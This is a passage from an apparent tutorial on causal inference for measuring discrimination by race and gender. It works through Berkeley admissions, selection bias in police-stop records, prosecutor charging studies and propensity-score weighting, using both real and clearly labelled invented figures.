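Each of these proposals needs a line between race, or whatever reveals it, and the rest of the file. Issa Kohler-Hausmann of Yale Law School argued in 2019 that no such line exists. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the sidewalk to let them pass. An anthropologist who measured the effect of capes on sidewalk behavior would misunderstand it, because people step aside for Royals, and the cape matters only because of what Royals are in that society. Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is likewise a position in a social order, and that its outward marks have effects only because of that order. Kohler-Hausmann concluded that nobody can define discrimination as the effect of a treatment called race.

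Weinberger replies that dressing a commoner in a cape is still a good test of whether people treat Royals and commoners differently on sidewalks. The test would not explain why Royals have their privileges or show whether those privileges are unjust, but a researcher who doubted that the two groups were treated differently would need it. That seems right, but the problem is harder when the decision-maker can see more about a person than a cape.

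Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, take up that problem. A prosecutor reads an arrest file and decides whether to bring charges. The usual measure of the effect of race is

$$E[Y(b, x) - Y(w, x)]$$

where b and w stand for perceiving the arrestee as Black or as white, and x is the rest of the file, such as prior arrests and the place of arrest. The formula treats race and x as two separate facts, and it compares arrestees for whom x is the same.

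Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that a prosecutor's perception of race includes beliefs about how Black and white people live, as well as skin color or ancestry. The formula would be valid if the prosecutor perceived only skin color or ancestry. They cite experiments in which names typical of Black Americans led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records, and in which people more readily described a push as violent when they thought the person pushing was Black.

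Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that an arrestee's record has no meaning apart from his race. If so, giving two arrestees the same file doesn't make them the same to the prosecutor. Suppose that police arrested a Black man and a white man in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighborhood of Brooklyn. The prosecutor expects a Black arrestee there but not a white one, so the matching location itself makes the two cases differ. Similarly, a clean record is less expected in a man who the prosecutor believes has faced a higher lifetime risk of arrest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the statistician's usual remedy, an "interaction" between race and record, because it still assumes two separate things that combine. They compare this to splitting the effect of reading the word "effect" into the effect of the letter e and the effect of the other five letters.

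A 2022 study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white arrestees with similar files at similar rates, and concluded that perceived race had limited effects there. Suppose, with invented figures, that police arrest Black people for half of their offenses and white people for a quarter. Two prior arrests then represent four offenses by a Black arrestee and eight by a white one. A prosecutor who wanted to treat equal conduct equally would charge the white arrestee more often, while one who wanted to treat equal records equally would charge both at the same rate. Only the second prosecutor satisfies FACE when the record stays fixed, but we can't tell from the data which of them is being fair.

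Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept the moral conclusions that people draw from many tests of discrimination, including the experiment by Kline and colleagues, but they conclude that a researcher has to state a theory of what race is and a view of which people deserve equal treatment. For FACE, this means that neither a zero nor a non-zero effect establishes whether a prosecutor discriminated until someone defends the choice of what to hold equal. Part of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument can be tested, since psychologists can measure what a name or a face leads people to believe. If prosecutors formed no further beliefs from race, the objection would be much weaker.

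When FACE is defined as a total effect, other attributes change along with race, but a researcher must still choose how they change for every person in the data. The blog post *Beneath Every Application of Causal Inference to ML Lies a Ridiculously Hard Social Science Problem* (2023) gives the example of Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a predominantly Black high school. If he had been white, he might be Greg, with the same grades at the same school. He might instead have an average of 3.9, to allow for the racial gap in grades at that school, or attend the mostly white school nearby and have 3.82, to allow for the national gap. An employer could treat Jamal the same as one of these Gregs and worse than another, so the effect for Jamal depends on which one the researcher picks.

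### Race as a summary of finer attributes

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, trace the dispute to a technical requirement called modularity. It must be possible to intervene on each variable in a causal model without the intervention itself changing another variable. If names and schooling are part of what race is, a model containing all three breaks this rule. They think the usual repairs don't help. Replacing race with perceived race fails because, if race is bound up with names and education, the perception of race will be bound up with the perception of names and education. Treating all such things as mere signals of race reduces race to appearance and ancestry, a view that constructivists reject.

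Mossé and colleagues solve this by using two models at different levels of detail. Suppose that researchers have trained a bird to peck at anything red. In the detailed model, a crimson object causes pecking, and in the simpler one a red object does. Changing an object from red to blue always involves changing it from some shade of red to some shade of blue, but this is no reason to doubt that redness makes the bird peck. A rule called an alignment connects the models by assigning each shade to a color. The simpler model is a sound summary if every change of shade that counts as a change from red to blue has the same effect on the bird. They call this condition causal consistency.

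On this account, a person is of a given race by having a particular combination of appearance, ancestry, name, schooling and social position, just as a thing is red by being crimson. Race causes a decision if changing these details in a way that changes the person's race would also change the decision. The potential outcomes in FACE are then well defined if two conditions hold, neither of which is stated in its definition.

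One condition is that X can't include the characteristics that make up race, because nobody can hold them fixed while changing race. So a researcher has to decide what belongs to the attribute before deciding what to adjust for. The US Supreme Court had to make this kind of decision about sex in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which an employer had fired a man for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Mossé and colleagues say that only a value judgement can settle which comparison is right.

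The other condition is that consistency holds at least approximately. Changing the name on a résumé from Greg to Jamal, or the university from Harvard to Howard, would typically change the race associated with the résumé. If employers react differently to the two changes, "the outcome if this person were Black" has more than one value. Mossé and colleagues regard whether consistency holds as largely an empirical matter. Others, including the philosopher Alexander Tolbert, are more doubtful. Tolbert's *Causal Agnosticism About Race* proposes that it is reasonable to withhold judgement on whether race is a cause. Mossé and colleagues' framework allows for his doubt, since the detailed changes might turn out to have too little in common, but it turns a dispute about what race is into questions researchers can partly test.

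### Leavitt's family of race effects

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that the two sides share a mistaken assumption, which is that a causal effect has to hold all else equal. Sen and Wasow accept it and study one element at a time. Kohler-Hausmann accepts it and gives up on the causal model. Leavitt follows Greiner and Rubin in starting from a decision-maker who could meet either of two people. If a prosecutor reads a file that states the arrestee's race z and other features v, the effect of race on that decision is

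$$y(1, v) - y(0, v')$$

and nothing in the potential outcomes framework requires v and v′ to be the same. The comparison makes sense because people assign others to racial categories by actual or presumed descent. A white man arrested in Brownsville is untypical, but he is still white, so race and neighborhood can vary separately in the file.

Many effects fit this pattern, depending on which features a researcher holds equal and how much weight each kind of file gets. Write ȳ(z, v) for the average response to a file with race z and features v. At one end is the all-else-equal effect, which compares files with the same features and averages over a single distribution ρ:

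$$\sum_v [\bar{y}(1, v) - \bar{y}(0, v)]\,\rho(v)$$

At the other end is the within-race effect, in which each race has the features that are common among its own members:

$$\sum_v \bar{y}(1, v)\,q_1(v) - \sum_v \bar{y}(0, v)\,q_0(v)$$

Here q₁ and q₀ are the distributions of the features within each race. Mixed effects hold some features equal and let others vary by race. For example, a study of police violence might hold equal whether a civilian openly carried a weapon, which can justify force, and let dress and neighborhood vary, since they can't justify it.

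Leavitt's main technical point concerns two different things that researchers call "confounding". The first is that certain decision-makers are more likely to receive certain files. If the prosecutors who charge most people also see most of the Black arrestees, their severity will look like an effect of race. Assigning files to prosecutors at random removes this problem. The second is that race is linked to other characteristics in the files. For example, Black arrestees tend to come from different neighborhoods than white ones. Researchers remove this link too, by pairing race with neighborhood at random. Leavitt proves that this second randomization doesn't make the estimate more reliable and only selects the all-else-equal effect as the one being estimated. A single experiment can recover every effect in the family if files are assigned at random and include every kind of file that has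 any weight in those effects.

### One campaign experiment, two answers

Leavitt applies this to an experiment that Zárate and colleagues published in 2024. A national sample of Hispanic adults read about a state representative, either "Josh Martin", described as White, or "Josué Martínez", described as Latino. They then heard a campaign speech, either entirely in English or with two sentences of Spanish in a native or an American accent. The same actor recorded every version. They rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined liking, trust, voting intention and feeling represented.

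Leavitt based the weights on the accents of real candidates for the US House of Representatives who ran Spanish-language advertisements between 2010 and 2018, 49 of them Anglo and 77 Hispanic.

| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Rating of the Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of real Anglo candidates | 96% | 4% |
| Share of real Hispanic candidates | 17% | 83% |
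| Share of all these candidates | 48% | 52% |

The all-else-equal effect is the difference between candidates with the same accent, which is 0 for one accent and −0.01 for the other. The overall estimate is −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.03, so it is indistinguishable from zero. The within-race effect weights each candidate's scores by how common each accent is among real candidates of the same ethnicity. The Hispanic candidate then scores about 0.60 (0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62) and the Anglo candidate about 0.50 (0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63), a difference of 0.10 with an interval from 0.04 to 0.15.

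The same ratings show a preference for the Hispanic candidate or no preference, depending on which effect is estimated. The within-race effect comes entirely from the accent, and respondents liked a native Spanish accent just as much in the Anglo candidate. Someone who thinks of speech as separate from ethnicity will say that respondents rewarded good Spanish. Leavitt answers that a native accent is part of what being a Hispanic candidate usually involves, and that a comparison relying on Anglo candidates with native accents describes almost nobody. Leavitt gives reasons for choosing one effect or the other but doesn't call either the true effect of race.

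The null result is also limited in scope, because both estimates leave out the English speeches, where the original study did find a preference for the Hispanic candidate. Leavitt estimates that perceiving the candidate as Hispanic raised the rating by 0.14 among people whose perception of his ethnicity followed the name and label.

The experiment also lends some support to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. The text stated the candidate's ethnicity, yet 35% of respondents perceived the Anglo candidate as Hispanic when he spoke with a native accent, compared with 8% when he spoke only English. When the Hispanic candidate had an American accent, 35% perceived him as White, compared with 6% when he spoke only English. The way a candidate spoke, which a researcher would put in X, changed what people perceived A to be.

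Leavitt's formulas also show what FACE and FACT measure when a researcher adjusts for X. Both are all-else-equal effects, and they differ only in their weights. Suppose the bank's two branches in the earlier example were instead two home districts, with each file stating the applicant's district, and files were assigned to loan officers at random. The bank's three figures are then members of Leavitt's family of effects. Weighting the districts by where all applicants live gives zero (FACE), and weighting them by where the women live gives −6 points (FACT). Weighting each gender by where its own applicants live gives −18 points, which is the within-group effect.

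That last figure is also the raw gap. In this case the within-group effect and demographic parity require the same thing of the bank, and anyone who chooses this effect for a protected attribute comes close to saying that the groups should have equal rates. Leavitt would still call the figure causal, because it compares how the same officers would respond to two files. Whether it measures discrimination depends on how the district is related to the attribute. Few people would say that living in a particular district is part of being a woman, but constructivists do say that living in a neighborhood like Brownsville is part of a person's race. A researcher who adjusts for neighborhood assumes that it is not.

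## Total effects, direct effects and selected data

Researchers who estimate a drug's effect from hospital records usually adjust for everything they know about the patients. Khademi and colleagues take much the same approach to gender and race. In data on the incomes of 46,033 adults, they adjust for 45 other features, including weekly hours of work. In the New York police data, they adjust for 73.

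Adjusting for recorded covariates suits drug studies because most of what a hospital records about a patient was true before the treatment began. Gender and race precede nearly everything else in a person's file, so education, occupation and criminal record are possible mediators, and adjusting for them removes part of the effect. Khademi and colleagues concede in a footnote that adjustment may be unnecessary for gender and race, and that their estimates are "likely to represent direct causal effects" rather than total ones.

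The formula for FACE describes a total effect, so the estimates probably measure something else.

### Splitting an effect at a mediator

Let M stand for a mediator, such as the department to which a student applies. M(1) is the department the student would choose as a woman, and M(0) is the one they would choose as a man. Y(a, m) is the decision for someone with attribute a who applies to department m. The total effect lets both the attribute and the department change:

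$$\text{TE} = E[Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))]$$

The controlled direct effect puts everyone in the same department m and changes only their gender:

$$\text{CDE}(m) = E[Y(1, m) - Y(0, m)]$$

Each department has its own controlled direct effect, and some can be positive while others are negative. The natural direct effect combines them by leaving each person in the department they would have chosen as a man:

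$$\text{NDE} = E[Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))]$$

The indirect effect keeps the university's treatment of the person fixed as that of a woman and changes only the department:

$$\text{NIE} = E[Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))]$$

When we add the natural direct effect and the indirect effect, the term Y(1, M(0)) cancels and the sum is the total effect.

The raw gap can also contain confounding. Bareinboim and Plecko (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, a conference tutorial, therefore write it as the direct effect plus the indirect effect plus a spurious part, which in the notation used here is

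$$[P(Y=1 \mid A=1) - P(Y(1)=1)] - [P(Y=1 \mid A=0) - P(Y(0)=1)]$$

The bank with two branches would approve 40% of its applicants whether all were women or all were men. The spurious part is therefore (28 − 40) − (46 − 40) = −18 points, which is the whole raw gap.

Opposite effects can also cancel within a direct effect. In Bareinboim and Plecko's tutorial, for example, an imaginary startup favors men under 40 and women over 40 by the same margin.

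### Berkeley's six largest departments

The dispute over admissions at Berkeley, which Kilbertus and colleagues retell, shows how far these effects can differ in real data. In the fall of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to Berkeley's graduate programs, according to *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, a set of course notes from DePaul University. Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications.

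| Department | Men applying | Admitted | Women applying | Admitted | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | +20 |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | +5 |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | −3 |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | +2 |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | −4 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | +1 |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% | −14 |

(The last figure is −14 rather than −15 because of rounding.) Departments A and B admitted more than 60% of their applicants. About half of the men applied to one of them, but only 7% of the women did.

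Suppose for now that the men and women who applied to the same department were alike in everything else that mattered for admission. The last column then lists the six controlled direct effects of being a woman. To combine them into a single direct effect, we have to choose whose applications to use as weights.

| Whose applications | Admitted at women's rates | Admitted at men's rates | Direct effect of being a woman |
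|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,835 women's | 30.3% | 30.3% | 0 |
| The 2,691 men's | 51.5% | 44.5% | +7 points |
| Everyone's | 42.9% | 38.8% | +4 points |

A researcher who adjusted for department would report an effect of 0 for FACT and +4 for FACE. FACT is zero because the six departments would have admitted almost exactly as many of the women who applied if they had judged them as they judged men. FACE also includes the men, for whom the effect is 7 points. About 190 more men would have got in if the departments had judged them as women. Most of this effect comes from department A, where a 20-point difference applies to a large number of men but is estimated from the results of 108 women.

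If nothing confounds gender, the raw gap of −14 points is the total effect, meaning that 14 more of every 100 women would have got in if they had been men from the start and had chosen departments as men did. The formulas above split it into a direct effect of +7 and an indirect effect of −21. We could also measure the direct effect in the departments that women chose, which gives a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of −14. Both splits add up to the total effect. A lawyer for the women would probably prefer the second, since it concerns the departments to which they applied.

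All the direct effects depend on the assumption that men and women in the same department were otherwise alike. Suppose that women expected to be unwelcome in department A, and only those with outstanding records applied. Their 82% admission rate would then partly reflect their records, and the department might have been treating them worse than equally good men. Because a student's record affects both the choice of department and the decision, adjusting for department requires adjusting for the record too. The total effect does not require this adjustment, because nothing causes gender.

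Bickel and two co-authors analysed the whole campus in 1975 and found about as many departments leaning towards women as towards men, few of them by a statistically significant margin. That is good evidence against widespread discrimination by admissions committees, but it doesn't show why women applied where they did, or whether the university should have funded more places in the departments they chose.

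### Equalizing the mediator instead of race

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with race and health. They often estimate the difference in illness between Black and white people after adjusting for income or education, and someone who agrees with Holland will doubt that this number is an effect of anything. VanderWeele and Robinson (2013), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, offer an interpretation that does not require anybody to manipulate race. They treat the race coefficient as the inequality that would remain if the adjusted variables had the same distribution in both groups. The hypothetical intervention changes people's incomes, and their race stays as it is. With a single adjusted variable M, the remaining inequality is

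$$\sum_m P(Y=1 \mid A=1, M=m)\,P(M=m \mid A=0) - P(Y=1 \mid A=0)$$

The first term takes the protected group's rate at each level of M and weights it by how common that level is in the other group.

Benmarhnia, Hajat and Kaufman (2021), in *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, illustrate this with fine particulate air pollution. A researcher estimates the gap in some illness between Black and white people, then estimates it again after adjusting for the pollution where they live and for confounders such as age. The second estimate is the inequality that would remain if Black people breathed the air that white people breathe, and the drop from the first estimate to the second is the part that operates through pollution. Benmarhnia and colleagues add that ordinary regression gives the wrong answer if race also affects something,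 such as income, that influences both illness and where people live. The researcher then needs other methods, such as weighting.

At Berkeley, the formula gives +7 points, the same as the natural direct effect weighted by the men's applications. Here, though, the number is a forecast of what would happen if women applied to departments in the same proportions as men. The forecast looks fragile because it assumes that department A would still have admitted 82% of women if about 560 had applied instead of 108. The department might not have had enough places, or the extra applicants might have been weaker.

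This interpretation is useful to a government that can change incomes or air quality and wants to know how much inequality would remain. It is less useful to someone who wants to know whether a particular decision-maker discriminates, because the remaining inequality includes the effect of everything the researcher left out. Nuru-Jeter, Michaels and colleagues (2018), in *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, point out that racial minorities in the United States have a fraction of the net worth of white people with the same income. Adjusting for income therefore leaves a large economic difference, which can be mistaken for an effect of race. They describe a study of mothers and infants in California in which the existence and size of a racial gap depended on whether the researchers adjusted for income or education, and on how they divided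 that measure into categories.

VanderWeele and Robinson also consider a stronger interpretation, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of skin color, parents' skin color, genetic background and cultural context. Researchers would have to treat all four as hypothetically changeable and control for everything that confounds them. The interpretation that equalizes incomes requires less of them, and most published regressions can support it. Few researchers say which interpretation they mean. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues reviewed 836 studies published in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* from 2013 to 2016 and found that 62% adjusted for race, socioeconomic position or both. Only a third of those gave a reason.

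### Adjusting for too much or too little

A researcher who studies discrimination can hide it by adjusting for a variable that is itself a product of discrimination, an error called included-variable bias. Leaving out a legitimate reason for a decision can make discrimination appear where there is none, which is called omitted-variable bias.

The same variable can lead to both errors. Suppose a company employs 100 men and 100 women, and gives bonuses to 50% of its senior staff and 10% of its junior staff, regardless of gender. It has promoted 60 of the men and 30 of the women to senior posts. The men have served longer on average, but this explains only part of the difference, because 50 of the women would be senior if the company had promoted them at the same rate as men with the same years of service.

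| | Senior | Bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 60 | 34 |
| 100 women | 30 | 22 |
| The same women, promoted as men with their years of service | 50 | 30 |

The raw gap in bonuses is 12 points. An analyst who adjusts for grade finds no gap, because senior women get bonuses as often as senior men, and could report that the company treats women fairly. An analyst who adjusts for nothing holds the company responsible for all 12 points, although 4 of them arise from women's shorter service. Adjusting for years of service but not for grade leaves a gap of 8 points, the part due to biased promotion.

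The 8 points are the right answer only if years of service are a legitimate basis for promotion. If women have shorter service because the company used to dismiss them when they became pregnant, the raw gap is the better measure. Statistical tests cannot distinguish these cases, because the figures would be the same in both.

One reply is to give up the search for a single number and examine each causal path. Bareinboim and Plecko imagine a jury that accepts differences in pay due to education but not those due to gender or age. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) turns this idea into a definition. The analyst lists the kinds of influence that business necessity excuses, and the direct, indirect or spurious part of the gap has to be zero unless it is on the list. (Whether a court would excuse an indirect effect is a separate, legal question.)

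The bonus example shows that these three categories can be too coarse. Gender affects bonuses only through grade, so the whole gap is indirect, but part of it runs through years of service and part through biased promotion. Separating the two parts requires the path-specific effects of Nabi and Shpitser. *Fair Enough?* (2023) notes that the finer the effect researchers aim for, the more likely they are to need assumptions that observational data can't support. Here they would have to assume that years of service capture every legitimate ground for promotion.

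The economists Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas draw a similar distinction between direct and systemic discrimination in a 2022 working paper. Direct discrimination is a difference in how a decision-maker treats people who look the same except for their group. Total discrimination is the difference in treatment between equally qualified people from different groups, whether or not they look the same on paper. Systemic discrimination is the part of the total that isn't direct, and it arises when equally qualified people reach the decision-maker with unequal records. If years of service are the qualification, the manager who awards the bonuses practises no direct discrimination, and the systemic discrimination against women is 8 points.

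This approach avoids a weakness of the indirect effect, which covers every consequence of gender, including the 4 points due to shorter service. But the analyst must define "equally qualified", and that choice plays the same role as the list of excused paths. Both proposals make the disagreement explicit, but an honest analyst using either could still arrive at 0, 8 or 12 points.

### The people police did not stop

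So far, the data have included everyone the decision concerned, but police records cover only the people officers stopped. If officers are more likely to stop Black people than white people who behave the same way, the records leave out more of the white people, and the two groups that remain are no longer comparable.

In an invented city, police officers see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white civilians in otherwise identical circumstances. In each group, 100 people appear to be committing a serious offense, 200 behave in a slightly suspicious way, and the other 700 do nothing unusual. Officers stop everyone in the first category and nobody in the last. They stop all 200 of the slightly suspicious Black civilians but only 20 of the white ones.

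| | Black: stopped | Arrested | White: stopped | Arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 100 | 60 (60%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Slightly suspicious | 200 | 20 (10%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| All stops | 300 | 80 (27%) | 120 | 51 (42.5%) |

Officers in this city stop Black civilians more readily than white civilians and, whether the apparent offense is minor or serious, arrest them more often after a stop. Yet someone who compares all the stops finds that being Black lowers the chance of arrest by 16 percentage points. This is because most of the Black civilians stopped had done little and officers let them go, while nearly all the white civilians stopped had apparently committed a serious offense.

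The true effect of race on arrest depends on which people we consider and when we imagine changing their race. Among the 420 people whom police stopped, being Black rather than white at the moment of the arrest decision raises the chance of arrest by 7 percentage points. If we imagine changing their race before the stop, the effect is nearly 10 points, because many of the Black civilians would not have been stopped if they had been white. Over all 2,000 encounters, the effect is about 3 points, because police arrest 80 of every 1,000 civilians if they are Black and 51 if they are white. That difference of 29 is over a third of the arrests of Black civilians.

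Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, made this criticism of a large body of research. In their diagram, race affects whether police stop someone and whether they use force, and an officer's unrecorded suspicion influences both. They write the usual comparison as

$$P(Y=1 \mid A=1, S=1) - P(Y=1 \mid A=0, S=1)$$

where S = 1 means that police stopped the person, and they leave the adjustment for other recorded variables implicit. They divide encounters into those in which police would stop a person of either race and those in which they would stop only a member of a minority. The white civilians in the records come from the first kind, and the minority civilians are a mixture of both. Nobody can tell from the record of a stop which kind it was. Knox and colleagues conclude that adding control variables often can't solve the problem, even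 for a researcher who only wants to know about the people in the records.

They then work out how large the true effect could be. This requires some assumptions of their own:

- Officers report every use of force.
- Officers never stop a white civilian in circumstances in which they would let a minority civilian pass.
- Force is at least as likely in encounters serious enough to lead to a stop regardless of race as in the discretionary ones.

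They also need an estimate of how many stops of minority civilians would not have happened if the civilians had been white, which they take from earlier research. They regard the second assumption as a simplification. It would be false, for example, if officers stopped white people in a Black neighborhood on suspicion of buying drugs. Dropping the drug stops from the data, however, made little difference to their results.

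Knox and colleagues applied this to the economist Roland Fryer's 2019 study of New York City. If race had no influence on stops, the records from 2003 to 2013 would imply that police handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians because of their race, and that 10% of the uses of force against them were discriminatory. The corrected estimates are about 56,000 civilians and 39%. These corrections depend on the estimate of biased stops, and Knox and colleagues later published a corrigendum about the values they had used for it in separate estimates for Black and for Hispanic civilians. It is harder to dispute that, if the assumptions hold, ignoring biased stops understates the effect of race on the use of force.

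The same objection applies to the stop-and-frisk estimates of Khademi and colleagues, since their outcome is an arrest after a stop. Knox and colleagues propose that researchers collect two numbers missing from police files, the total encounters with minority civilians and the total with white civilians in comparable circumstances. In the invented city, dividing each group's arrests by its 1,000 encounters and comparing the rates gives the 3-point effect.

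### When one decision follows another

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, think this criticism goes too far. In their study of prosecutors, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss, a police officer decides whether to arrest someone, and a prosecutor then reads the file and decides whether to bring charges. Like Greiner and Rubin, Gaebler and colleagues treat the decision-maker's perception of race as the cause. For a study of the prosecutor, the arrest and everything in the file are therefore background variables, even if the officer was biased.

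They define their effect as the difference in charging if the prosecutor perceived each arrested person as Black rather than white:

$$E[Y(b) - Y(w) \mid S=1]$$

Here S = 1 means that police arrested the person. To estimate it, a researcher compares Black and white arrestees with the same recorded variables and averages the differences over everyone arrested:

$$\sum_x \big[P(Y=1 \mid A=1, X=x, S=1) - P(Y=1 \mid A=0, X=x, S=1)\big]\,P(X=x \mid S=1)$$

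This works under a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same X, perceived race must be unrelated to what the prosecutor would do under either perceived race. In practice, X has to include nearly everything that influences the prosecutor, but it can leave out factors that influenced only the officer.

The formula also works in the invented city if the records show how serious each person's conduct looked. The difference is 10 points in the 200 stops for serious conduct and 5 points in the 220 stops for slight suspicion. The weighted average is 7 points, which is the correct effect of race at the moment of the arrest decision. Without the data on seriousness, the researcher gets −16 points.

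Gaebler and colleagues ran simulations of this kind with biased officers who also wrote biased reports. The simulated Black civilians were less often involved in drug dealing than the white ones, so the files on Black arrestees tended to be weaker. Estimates that accounted for the officers' reports recovered the prosecutors' true bias at every level of police bias. Estimates that left the reports out always understated it, because the weaker files made the prosecutors look more lenient towards Black people than they were. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time with the reports and 1% to 30% of the time without them.

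Gaebler and colleagues then analyzed felony arrests in a large American county from 2013 to 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of 14,686 Black arrestees and 50% of 11,232 white arrestees. After adjustment for criminal history, the alleged offense and other details of the case, the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black arrestees than for white arrestees, with a confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. Prosecutors also charged 51% of the men and 45% of the women, and adjustment reduced this gap from 6 points to 2.5. Both results concern only the prosecutors' decisions, and Gaebler and colleagues stress that the results do not measure bias in arrests, police reports or criminal histories.

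Gaebler and colleagues note that their effect has the same formula as one that Knox and colleagues define, the controlled direct effect among people in the records. Knox and colleagues say that this effect can't be estimated from the records unless nothing unrecorded influences both the stop and the use of force, an assumption they call untenable. Subset ignorability is a similar assumption, and the dispute is mainly over whether it is plausible, which depends on the setting. A prosecutor decides mostly from a written file that a researcher may be able to obtain, whereas an officer who uses force seconds after a stop is reacting to things that nobody writes down. Gaebler and colleagues accept that cases with a single decision-maker, and the use of force in particular, are much harder, because it is difficult to imagine an officer's perception of race changing halfway through an encounter.

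They also disagree about which effect matters. Knox and colleagues want to include the harm that begins with the stop. Gaebler and colleagues reply that an effect counted from the stop also leaves out earlier decisions, such as the decision to patrol that neighborhood. Any total effect becomes the effect of a later stage if the starting point is moved back. Gaebler and colleagues don't consider even birth a natural starting point, since the parents' race influenced what came before. So a claim about the "total effect" of race on arrest needs to include its starting point. For the question of whether officers treat the people they meet equally, the right starting point seems to be the moment an officer first sees someone, but the records of that moment are missing.

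*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) combines two older tests, each of which can find discrimination where there is none. The benchmark test compares how often decision-makers act against each group, and it misleads if one group more often does something that warrants action. The outcome test compares how often the action succeeds, for example how often a search turns up a weapon. Officers who apply the same standard to everyone can still have different success rates for different groups if one group has a larger share of people who are very likely to be carrying a weapon.

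Gaebler and Goel prove that, under an assumption that holds approximately in the lending, education and criminal justice data they examined, at least one of the two tests must be right, so when the tests agree, both are right. In the invented city, police stop 300 Black and 120 white civilians per 1,000, and 27% of the stops of Black civilians and 42.5% of the stops of white civilians lead to an arrest. If we count an arrest as a success, both tests indicate discrimination against Black civilians in the decision to stop them. The 16-point difference in arrest rates, which seemed to favor Black civilians, is then evidence that officers needed less reason to stop them.

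Gaebler and Goel applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found widespread racial discrimination. The test shows which group the decision-makers disadvantage, but it does not estimate how many percentage points race adds to anyone's chance of arrest, so it can't replace an estimate of FACE or FACT.

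## Estimating the effect by weighting and matching

Researchers can't observe how a bank would have treated its female applicants had they been men, so they look for men whose results might serve as an estimate. Khademi and colleagues estimate FACE by weighting the data, counting some people more than others until the men and women look similar, and FACT by matching each woman with similar men. Both methods need the same four assumptions.

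### The assumptions

Consistency means that the outcome in the records is the potential outcome for the attribute the person actually has:

$$Y = A\,Y(1) + (1 - A)\,Y(0)$$

If the bank refused a woman, that refusal is her Y(1). This is hard to deny if the A in the data is the attribute whose effect we want. The "Adult" data, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census that fairness researchers often use, contain people's own descriptions of their race and their answers to a question worded to capture biological sex, according to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024). But an employer acts on the race and sex they perceive, which can differ from the recorded ones. In New York's records of police stops, the officer fills in the race, so the recorded value is closer to the perceived race that Greiner and Rubin treat as the cause.

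Overlap means that every kind of person in the data could be found in either group:

$$0 < P(A=1 \mid X=x) < 1 \text{ for every } x$$

*ATE I*, an online tutorial on average effects, gives a stricter version of overlap in which the probability must stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Overlap has to hold within every combination of the recorded variables. Khademi and colleagues state the overlap condition correctly but then explain it as meaning that each value of the attribute has a non-zero probability. Any data set with both men and women meets that weaker condition, even the hiring pool in which every woman had a PhD and every man only a master's degree.

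The third assumption, that one person's attribute does not affect another person's outcome, is doubtful for income data because many of the people are married. If a wife works fewer hours because her husband earns a good salary, her income depends on how employers treat him. Khademi and colleagues consider the assumption plausible for their data, but they list family ties among the things future work should allow for.

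Unconfoundedness, or no unmeasured confounding, means that among people with the same X, knowing someone's gender doesn't help predict how the bank would treat them as a woman or as a man. This assumption is harder to believe when X contains mediators. At Berkeley, for example, men and women who applied to the same department may have had different records.

### Weighting the two-branch bank

Weighting starts from the propensity score, written e(x), which here is the probability that an applicant at a given branch is a woman. At the two-branch bank, 200 of the 1,000 applicants at branch 1 are women and 800 of the 1,000 at branch 2, so e is 0.2 at one branch and 0.8 at the other. Each person then gets a stabilized weight, the overall share of their group divided by the probability of being in that group given their characteristics:

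$$sw_i = \frac{P(A = a_i)}{P(A = a_i \mid X = x_i)}$$

Half of all applicants are women, so a woman gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 at branch 1 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 at branch 2. For men, the two weights are swapped. Applicants whose sex is rare at their branch get more weight because they also represent the missing applicants of that sex.

| | Branch 1 | Branch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that an applicant is a woman | 0.2 | 0.8 |
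| Weight of each woman | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Women, before and after weighting | 200 → 500 | 800 → 500 |
| Women approved, before and after | 120 → 300 | 160 → 100 |
| Weight of each man | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Men, before and after weighting | 800 → 500 | 200 → 500 |
| Men approved, before and after | 400 → 250 | 60 → 150 |

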